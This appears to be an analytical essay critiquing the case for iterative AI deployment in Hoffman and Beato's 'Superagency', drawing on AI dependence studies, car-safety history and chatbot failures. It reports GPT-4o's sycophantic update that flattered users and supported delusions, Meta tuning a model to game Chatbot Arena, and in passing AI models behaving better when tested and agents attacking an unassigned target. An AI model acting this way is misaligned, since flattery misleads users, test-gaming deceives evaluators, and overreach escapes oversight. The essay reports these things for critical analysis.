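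Liu and colleagues randomly assigned American adults to work with or without GPT-5. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered questions about reading passages in the third. One group had GPT-5's help on the early problems, until the researchers removed it without warning. Both groups worked on the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem and lost no money for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

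| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved unaided: had used AI | Solved unaided: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second row is the fairest test of the effect on fractions. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The researchers corrected this by testing participants before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved then fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

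In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked it for hints or explanations. People who asked for hints or explanations did about as well as those who never had AI. The researchers did not assign people to use AI in a particular way, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers, although the groups started with similar scores.

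The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or grows. People might also try harder if a grade or a job were at stake. Still, the result is directly relevant to Hoffman's hope for a tutor for every child. A child may learn a great deal from such a tutor or ask it for the answers, and most adults in this experiment asked for the answers.

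Hoffman and Beato can reply that people always lose some skills when they gain a tool, and are often right not to mind. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, writing that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing power over her life. Liu and colleagues answer that fractions are different because children need them to learn algebra. Whether the loss matters therefore depends largely on which skills people give up, and at what age.

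### Judgment and dependence in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied whether Claude makes people less able to live by their own judgment. They define a person as disempowered if her beliefs become less accurate, if her judgments of value are no longer her own, or if her actions conflict with her values. This differs from Hoffman and Beato's idea of agency. Someone who asks Claude to write a message ending her marriage, and sends it within a minute, has used a powerful tool to do what she chose, but if she regrets it at once because the words were not hers, she has acted against her own values.

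The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations from one week in December 2025. Because they could not see what users did afterward, they mostly measured the potential for harm. Anthropic reports a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential daily.

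The harm mostly involved personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Claude sometimes assured people that their fears of surveillance were correct, or wrote romantic messages that they sent unchanged. Some users later wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. Anthropic stresses that users asked for answers and gave up their judgment voluntarily, without pressure from Claude.

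These figures are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two ratings could count as agreeing even if a person called a conversation moderate and the model called it severe. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Even so, the researchers had reason to think they had missed cases, because someone harmed by a conversation may never return to mention it.

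Users' ratings are the hardest finding to reconcile with the case for mass use. In a separate sample of rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting something they had done, but people who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation well. A developer that relied on these ratings could mistake disempowering replies for good ones. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

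The proportion of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why. Its models had become less likely to flatter people, so the cause may lie with the users, who perhaps confided more as they grew used to Claude. The mix of people who rated conversations may also have changed. Hoffman and Beato can fairly point out that Anthropic discovered this by studying public use. But it did so by analysing its records, since users were mostly satisfied.

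### Evidence that people gain

Most uses of AI in these studies went well. Liu's participants solved more problems and gave up less often while they had GPT-5. Sharma and colleagues found no meaningful potential for disempowerment in the vast majority of conversations. In the research that Anthropic opened to outsiders, the Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's work instead of copying it. Disagreements with Claude often led people to clarify what they wanted. This is good evidence that people commonly stay in charge of the work, though the group also found that they varied in how much of the result they understood.

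The Stanford group also found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Users most often brought Claude such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. This is close to the expertise on demand that Hoffman promises. For example, a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may learn that her eviction notice is invalid. But the group did not measure whether Claude's advice was correct, so we don't know how many of these people were better off.

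Dependence can also be hard to interpret. About a quarter of the heavily reliant users Sharma and colleagues identified seemed to have no working human support, in some cases because they had rejected it. Taking Claude away from someone with nobody else to talk to would not by itself restore their independence.

People can also lose agency when someone else uses AI. Longer View's *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract*, a reader's review, calls the book's optimism more advocacy than analysis and discusses two of its examples. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, used facial recognition to turn away people on a list of banned visitors, even if they had tickets. A car might detect alcohol in its driver's blood and not start. Hoffman and Beato write that almost all laws depend on people's "voluntary decision to comply with them", and the reviewer agrees that people have agency only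 if they have a choice. The car would save lives by taking away the driver's choice to break the law.

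## What the history of the car shows

The car is also Hoffman's main evidence that a society can adopt a dangerous machine early and make it safer by using it. He was making the comparison before the book came out, when *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported his view that AI's risks are merely speed bumps. The book argues that AI today resembles the car at the start of the twentieth century, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Reid Hoffman Says AI Isn't an 'Arms Race'*.

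In Hoffman's account, companies sold cars before anyone knew how to make them safe, and engineers then learned what to fix. He told Marketplace that if regulators had insisted on zero deaths first, there would have been no cars and no suburbs, and the middle class would have grown much less. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he says cars can go faster today partly because of better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts, and concludes that innovation "actually leads to safety". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that iterative deployment "worked for cars" and did not mean an absence of regulation. The government later decided that cars should have seat belts, and insisted when the industry pushed back.

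A standard of zero deaths is easy to reject because it would also ban ladders, which kill people too. The harder question is how long safety measures took to be adopted once people knew that cars killed and how to prevent some of the deaths.

In their introduction, Hoffman and Beato recall early critics who thought the car was bad for family life. Other critics objected to the deaths it caused. In 1922 the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the "buzzwagon" for nearly 15,000 violent deaths the year before, according to Streetsblog SF's *How America’s Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015). These critics were right about the danger. Annual deaths reached almost 55,000 in 1972, according to the National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024).

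### Rules for drivers came before rules for cars

Governments began regulating cars before they were common. Segrave's *Taming the Automobile* (2024) describes how American officials wrote rules on speed and licences between 1895 and 1903. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, and 36 people died in traffic that year. In 1908 it had 198,400 vehicles and 751 traffic deaths.

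Hoffman's sequence, in which regulation follows once a technology has spread, is therefore too simple. But the early rules fit his preference for small, specific measures, since they mostly governed how people drove and left car design to manufacturers.

Segrave also describes a small, wealthy group that fought regulation, weakened the rules it could not block and tried to write others itself. He argues that the industry imposed the car on society from the top down, whereas many innovations spread from the bottom up. This fits poorly with Superagency's use of the car as an example of what happens when ordinary people gain a new power, though the period Segrave covers ends five years before the Model T made cars affordable to many families.

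The industry also influenced how people measured the harm. According to Streetsblog SF, car companies preferred to count deaths per mile travelled, which drew attention to improvements and away from the danger of letting driving spread. In 1924 a national conference convened by Herbert Hoover adopted deaths per vehicle, a measure favoured by the carmakers' trade association. The earliest official figures show its appeal. Between 1900 and 1907, deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles fell by a tenth, from 450 to 406, while the number of people killed each year rose sixteenfold, from 36 to 581. An AI company could likewise truthfully report fewer harmful answers per million conversations while the number of people harmed grew.

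Even so, deaths per mile have fallen by more than 90 percent. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a US rate of 18.65 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1923, the first year for which anyone estimated mileage, and 1.38 in 2023. The Federal Highway Administration's rates for earlier years are therefore probably later reconstructions and less reliable.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, so its figures are lower than the Council's. Its rate for 2023 is 1.26. Its latest estimate, from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), is 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

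| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36.00 | Federal Highway Administration |
| 1907 | 40.35 | Federal Highway Administration |
| 1923 | 18.65 | National Safety Council |
| 2014 | 1.08 | NHTSA |
| 2019 | 1.11 | NHTSA |
| 2021 | 1.38 | NHTSA |
| 2024 | 1.19 | NHTSA |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | NHTSA |

The improvement has not been steady, so years of use and invention do not guarantee that a product keeps getting safer. The rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and in 2025 it was still slightly higher than in 2014. Carmakers had meanwhile added systems that warn of a collision or steer a drifting car back into its lane. The World Economic Forum's *This is how car safety has improved over the past 60 years* (2021) said it was not yet clear whether these systems had any meaningful benefit.

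### From *Unsafe at Any Speed* to the belt laws

Carmakers offered factory-fitted lap belts as an option in some cars from 1956, according to Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA. The government did not require belts for more than a decade. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he blamed deaths on the design of cars as well as on drivers. Congress passed a federal safety act in 1966. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) dates the belt regulation to 1967, and it applied to new cars from 1968. By Kahane's figures, about 270,000 occupants of cars and light trucks died between 1960 and 1967. Belts would have saved only some of them, and only if worn.

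Only 14 per cent of Americans regularly wore seat belts in the early 1980s, according to *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020). Regulators had recognised by 1972 that few people wore belts, and soon required new cars to have either automatic belts or an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Carmakers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. Roos quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissals at the height of Watergate. In 1974 Congress abolished the requirement and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

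NHTSA tried again in 1977 with a rule requiring protection that worked without any action by the driver. Carmakers chose automatic belts because they cost less than airbags, then added a release latch that let people disconnect them. The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in 1981, but two years later the Supreme Court held that it could not do so without a proper explanation.

As a compromise, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ruled in 1984 that carmakers would have to install airbags or automatic belts unless states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws. Executives of General Motors and Chrysler then lobbied state legislators for belt laws, since their cars already had belts. New York passed the first, with a $50 fine, and officials there said belt use reached 70 per cent in less than a year. But at least eight states refused, and many of the laws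 that did pass were too weak to meet Dole's conditions. The carmakers eventually had to install airbags too.

Hoffman is right that the industry resisted and the government insisted. But drivers and their elected representatives led the revolt against the seat-belt interlock, and by the mid-1980s carmakers were campaigning for belt laws to escape a costlier rule. This complicates the idea that mass use teaches people what a technology needs. Americans had driven for generations and knew that crashes killed, yet most did not wear seat belts until the law required it. New Hampshire still had no such law for adults in 2020, and belt use there had stalled at 70 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent nationally.

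### Why fewer people died

Deaths per mile among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane separates the part of this fall due to vehicles from the part due to other causes, including safer roads, faster ambulances, better surgery and action against drunk driving. The other causes also include changes that weren't intended to improve safety. The share of young drivers shrank, women drove a larger share of the miles, and people moved from the countryside to metropolitan areas, where driving is less dangerous per mile.

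Kahane sets each measure at about 100 in 1960. Total risk is the product of the other two, which gives the 1983 total below.

| Risk to occupants per mile | 1960 | 1983 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to vehicles, including belt use | 100 | 87 | 44 |
| Due to everything else | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 19 |

By 1983 seat belts had been required in new cars for fifteen years, but vehicle improvements had cut the risk by only about 13 per cent, while other factors had cut it by nearly half. Much of that larger fall came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and the country completed many of its Interstate highways. After 1983 vehicles and belt use accounted for most of the improvement. The figures understate some other gains because harmful trends offset them. For example, the share of deaths involving alcohol-impaired driving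 fell from more than 40 per cent in 1984 to 31 per cent in 2012, but over the same period the number of older drivers grew and more people moved to outer suburbs, where they drove farther and faster.

Law and design also worked together. Kahane counts belt use as a vehicle improvement, though police and legislators did much to increase it. The number of lives that vehicle technology saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as state laws prompted millions of people to buckle belts that had been in their cars for years.

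Deaths per mile had fallen a long way before the federal government regulated the design of cars. Kahane's figures for 1960 work out at 4.3 occupant deaths per 100 million miles. They leave out pedestrians and others outside the vehicle, but even if those people made up a third of all deaths, the full rate would have been about 6.4, roughly a third of the 1923 rate. Drivers, road builders, doctors and state governments had therefore already achieved a great deal, which is good evidence for Hoffman and Beato's view that a society learns to live with a technology by using it.

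### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He worked backwards from the people who died, since nobody can count those who survived because of a seat belt. Since 1975 NHTSA had published 82 evaluations of safety standards and technologies, estimating how much each reduced deaths, if at all. Its researchers compared vehicles built just before and just after a feature was introduced. For each fatal case in the federal crash records, Kahane identified the vehicle's safety features and used these estimates to calculate how many people would have died in similar crashes without them.

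Suppose the features reduce the risk of death by the fractions e₁, e₂ and e₃. Then

deaths without the features = actual deaths ÷ [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)]

His example starts with 381 drivers who died in frontal collisions while wearing belts, in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Airbags reduce the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 per cent, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts reduce it by 42 per cent, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. Energy-absorbing columns reduce it by 12.1 per cent, so without any of the three features, 1,000 would have died. In his example, the three features therefore saved 619 drivers.

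Kahane's total includes lives saved by features that carmakers installed before a rule required them or without any rule, so it does not measure the effect of regulation alone. The method also assumes that every crash would have happened even without the safety features. If people drive faster because their cars protect them, which is close to what Hoffman says happened, some crashes would not have occurred in less protective cars and the estimate is too high. NHTSA was also assessing its own rules. Still, the estimate is based on actual crashes, and belts account for so much of it, 329,715 lives according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), that a moderate error would not change the overall conclusion.

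Measurement also separates useful inventions from those that only sound useful. The summary of Hoffman's interview on the Bankless podcast, titled *Superagency*, credits deployment with producing seat belts and anti-lock brakes. Kahane reviewed anti-lock brakes for cars but did not include them among the technologies whose saved lives he counted. Similarly, after a developer adds a safeguard to a chatbot, someone still needs to check whether fewer people come to harm.

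### Could the rules have come earlier?

Nobody could have written the 1968 rules in 1900. There were too few cars to show how people died in them, and there were no motorways where high-speed crashes could happen. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, needed sensors and computers that did not yet exist. Regulators also had to learn from their own mistakes. The interlock failed because they had misjudged drivers. Airbags saved many adults but could kill small children, so manufacturers redesigned them in the late 1990s and later fitted versions that detect a child or deploy more gently. This is close to iterative deployment, because NHTSA and the carmakers learned from how cars performed in use.

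The Center for Public Health Law's timeline includes a detail that fits the book's argument less well. It records that airbags were killing elderly women and small children in 1998, and notes that this danger was "known at the time". The danger of driving without seat belts was also known before the government required them. The government could not have required belts in 1900, but it could have in 1956, when carmakers were already selling them. Ignorance had little to do with why it took another twelve years, or why almost thirty passed before states began to make people wear them.

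Nearly 600,000 occupants of cars and light trucks died from 1968 to 1984, when new cars had belts but most people did not wear them. In 2012, when 86 per cent of people wore belts, Kahane's estimates imply that belts prevented nearly a third of the occupant deaths that would otherwise have occurred. If wearing belts had prevented even one in five of the earlier deaths, about 120,000 more people would have survived. Early release did not cause all of these avoidable deaths, since drivers could have worn their belts for free. But Hoffman's claim that the method worked for cars leaves out how many people died between the discovery of a remedy and its widespread use.

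People outside the car gained much less. Of the 613,501 lives in Kahane's estimate, only 2,935, less than half of one per cent, were those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. His study excludes other protections, such as better street design. Still, the gap fits the way markets work, because car buyers will pay for airbags that protect them, while pedestrians are not customers. An AI company has a similar reason to fix a fault that annoys its subscribers before one that harms somebody else.

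The resistance of firms is weaker evidence against the book than it may seem, because Hoffman includes it in his own story. But it does show how much that story depends on people outside the industry: Nader, Congress, the insurers who sued the Reagan administration, and the courts. In Fortune (2025), Hoffman agreed, when asked, that it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's rigorous regulation of technology. He could still favour firm rules where they matter, but the history of the seat belt is a poor argument for easing up.

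Cars are also less safe than airliners and buses. The National Academies report that over ten years, the death rate per passenger mile in cars and light trucks was 595 times that of scheduled airlines and more than 20 times that of buses. Professionals operate airliners and buses, so the gap does not measure the effect of regulation. But it does show that people can get used to a machine long before it is as safe as the alternatives.

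### Where cars and AI differ

Hoffman does not apply the comparison to every risk. He told Fortune that he measures risks against the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous than the flight, and does not worry much about a risk of that size. He treated a risk to humanity's existence as a different case. The table compares cars and AI on the features that determine whether the history of cars is a useful guide to AI.

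| Feature | Cars | AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single accident | Usually a few deaths | Possibly a catastrophe in many places at once | Defeats it for the most dangerous systems |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months | Weakens it |
| Ease of recall | Owners must bring the car in | Immediate for hosted services, impossible for downloaded models | Strengthens it for hosted services, defeats it for open weights |
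| Visibility of harm | Public records of nearly every death | Users may never notice | Weakens it |
| Whether the product acts by itself | Only if driverless | Increasingly | Defeats it for systems that can evade correction |

Road deaths happen a few at a time, so researchers can learn from them. Even a very bad crash leaves the engineers, hospitals and regulators in place to study it. NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025. If these were independent events, chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 190, the square root of that number. The 6.7 per cent fall from 2024 was more than ten times as large, so it almost certainly reflects a real change. No such series exists for the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, a disaster that happens once and leaves nobody to learn from it. The history of the car cannot show that such a disaster is unlikely or that people would recover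 from it. Hoffman concedes much of this when he calls for firm measures against extreme misuse. The analogy therefore fails for the most dangerous systems, but it may still hold for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

Because car designs changed slowly, it took a long time to learn what made cars safer and to get fixes onto the road. Electronic stability control reached every new car in 2012, but only about a fifth of the cars and light trucks on the road had it that year. It still saved an estimated 1,362 lives. An AI company can send a correction to all its users much faster. But it can also replace a model before anyone has finished studying the old one, whereas NHTSA could spend years comparing cars with and without a new feature.

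Driverless cars already raise this problem. At the 2025 death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than ordinary traffic. If the company updates the software after 50 million miles, it has to decide whether those miles still count. Common faults in AI models are easier to measure, because a developer can run two models side by side and compare thousands of answers in a day. The speed at which AI changes therefore weakens the analogy with cars, most of all for rare, serious harms, but the analogy still has some value.

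An AI model that stays on the company's computers is easier to recall than a car. Cars without the 1968 safety features remained common until the mid-1970s because their owners kept driving them. Open-weight models are harder to recall than old cars, because a car eventually wears out but a downloaded model works as well in ten years as it does today.

A road death leaves a body, a police report and an insurance claim. NHTSA has kept a detailed census of fatal crashes since 1975, and Kahane could not have made his estimate without it. Many of AI's harms leave no such trace. If a chatbot persuades someone of something false, that person may be pleased with the conversation, and the company holds the records. This makes the analogy with cars much weaker for gradual harms, though an equivalent census for AI would reduce the problem.

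Visible harm can also stop attracting attention. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized", and contrasts it with the headlines that follow when a driverless taxi has trouble near roadworks. With AI, too, a spectacular failure may provoke an inquiry while people get used to thousands of ordinary ones.

The last difference is that a traditional car goes nowhere without a driver, so early lawmakers could regulate the car by regulating a person, with speed limits, licences and penalties. They could also trust a test, since a car does not brake better because it is being tested. AI models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target that nobody had given them. Where a system can hide its faults or resist correction, the history of the car is no guide. When a chatbot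 only answers questions, a person still decides what to do with the answer, so the comparison still holds, though less strongly.

Driverless cars fall between the two. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the objection that a carmaker should not excuse deaths in public road tests by pointing out that human drivers kill people too, just as a drug company cannot avoid clinical trial rules by pointing out that some of its patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this objection and the statistical case for driverless cars compelling, and expects public policy to be hard to settle. The early licence laws offer little help because they were written to test human drivers.

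## What public use of chatbots has revealed and repaired

Nobody keeps a complete count of the harms AI causes, as NHTSA does for fatal crashes, so the evidence on whether public use makes chatbots safer comes from a few faults that companies, journalists or researchers have described in detail. OpenAI has published the most about its own faults, and its accounts are unusually frank, but it chose what to measure and publish.

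### The update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The model praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

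ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some probably did not open it while the update was live. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. Staff watched the first users' reactions for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

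The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

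An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.69. If they make up 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. The order switches at about 43 per cent, so several changes that are harmless individually can together make the model favour flattery. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial when its staff tested it separately.

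Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. The company released the update, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

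Trial users encountered the same flattery as the public, but OpenAI recorded their reactions as ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and on those measures the flattery looked like an improvement. After the release, many people described the problem in their own words. A larger trial with the same measures would only have given the same favourable result with more statistical confidence.

This case supports Hoffman and Beato's argument. Within days, the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's process had missed, and the company reversed it quickly because the model ran on its own computers. But testing before release could have caught the fault, since a tester need only describe a foolish plan and see whether the model praises it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have trained and released a model whose goals so clearly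 differed from the ones the company wanted.

According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato want developers to start with small groups of users, set clear measures of success and failure, and be ready to withdraw a system. OpenAI did all of this, but it measured success in a way that rewarded the fault.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance, so people had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

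### People in distress

In drawing lessons from the episode, OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This supports Hoffman and Beato's point that developers cannot foresee how people will use a general-purpose tool. It also meant that people had been bringing serious troubles to a product that OpenAI had not designed mainly for that purpose.

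Some of those people were in danger. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. In early September 2025, the company began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

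OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million by then, so this is about 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused their distress or responded badly to it.

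| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies on hard test cases, August to October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
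| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The estimated numbers of people are uncertain because the signs are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one untroubled user in 1,000, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI compares this to medical tests, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease is rare. Some people also appear in more than one row.

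The improvement is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. The largest figures, in the last column, come from cases that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and almost any different model would do better on a list of its predecessor's failures. The clinicians' figures, which are the smallest, avoid some of this problem because people with relevant training judged the replies. However, the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5 that it replaced, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

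OpenAI's percentages do not show how many people ChatGPT still answers badly. If the August model mishandled one in ten of the 1.2 million weekly conversations about suicide, a 65 per cent reduction would cut the number from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If it mishandled one in 100, the same reduction would cut the number from 12,000 to 4,200.

OpenAI could have found much of this earlier. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the tests for delusions, psychosis and mania, and for emotional dependence, did not exist when OpenAI released the August model. Clinicians wrote such tests a few weeks later, and they could have done so earlier without waiting for real patients. OpenAI did already test for self-harm, and that test detected part of the problem before release. The August model gave an acceptable reply in 87 per cent of the hard cases about people who intended to harm themselves,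 and the October version did so in 93 per cent.

Public use contributed to this repair differently than it did to the April reversal. Few people in a crisis can notice that a chatbot has handled them badly, let alone report it. OpenAI and the clinicians found the problem by studying what people had written, then measured it, retrained the model and measured it again. The October version came seven weeks after the August one, but people had been using ChatGPT since late 2022, and their conversations became useful evidence only once the company decided to look for this kind of harm in them.

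### Known faults that stay unrepaired

Users also discovered soon after ChatGPT's release that it invented legal cases, academic papers and news stories. Shortform mentions this in its criticism of the book's account, and reports that Hoffman and Beato count false information among the problems that only large-scale use could reveal. Because the fault was common and anyone could expose it by looking for a cited case in a law library, it should have been among the first to disappear under the theory of iterative deployment.

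Chatbots were still giving false answers three years later. OpenAI tests its models on about 4,000 short factual questions, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave false answers to 49 per cent of them. These questions differ from ordinary use, so the result does not mean that half of ChatGPT's everyday answers were false. The October version handled people in distress much better, but it gave false answers to 52 per cent of the test questions, about 120 more than before. The increase may have nothing to do with the change in how it handled distress. Still, retraining a whole model to fix one behaviour can change others, so developers have to measure the old faults again each time.

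Chatbots still invent facts because developers can detect the fault but don't know how to remove it. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT's flattery by restoring the previous model, but all its earlier models invent facts too. Public use is very good at revealing such faults, but after the first few thousand complaints, more add little and progress depends on research.

Governments have also intervened before a company finished its own repair. In June 2026, the United States responded to the jailbreak of Anthropic's models by taking them away from every foreign user, including those who had never tried to get around a safeguard. This was much cruder than the fix Anthropic was working on. OpenAI could take its time over its handling of people in distress because no rule set a deadline.

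### Chatbot Arena and the public as judge

Most users see only one model's answer. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, lets them compare answers from two. This is close in spirit to *Superagency*, which has a chapter called "Testing, Testing, 1, 2, ∞". Hoffman suggests benchmarking a technology, which means measuring it with standard tests, before drafting new laws for it.

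A visitor to the Arena types any question and receives answers from two models without their names. She votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that had met only weak opponents would then rank too high. They use the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that people also apply to sports. It gives every model a score R and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, on the assumption that

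chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 per cent of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent. The method can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A would usually beat C.

One advantage of this test is that developers cannot study the questions in advance, because the public keeps writing new ones. Another is that the questions can change as people find new uses for AI. Arena reports in *$100M in eight months* that it has more than 10 million monthly visitors and has collected over 82 million votes.

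#### A clear success

Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that ranked high on the Arena's leaderboard. Users soon complained, and The Decoder reported that their complaints led Meta to admit it had tuned this version for the Arena. The untuned version scored much worse. The high rank misled people who used it to choose a model, but anyone could check it by comparing the two versions, and many people had a reason to do so.

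Testing before release could not have found this fault, because Meta had tuned the model for the test. The public found it by noticing that the ranking did not match their own experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a company that wants a ranking for a model just before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the company releases a different one, the Arena removes the model until the Arena has retested it.

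#### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of the Arena's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

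Choosing the best of many versions raises a score partly through luck. Any score based on a few thousand votes is uncertain, so some versions will score higher than they deserve. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on those scores was about 20 points in either direction. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

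Some versions also please voters more than others. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. A company that tries 27 versions can pick the one that Arena voters like best.

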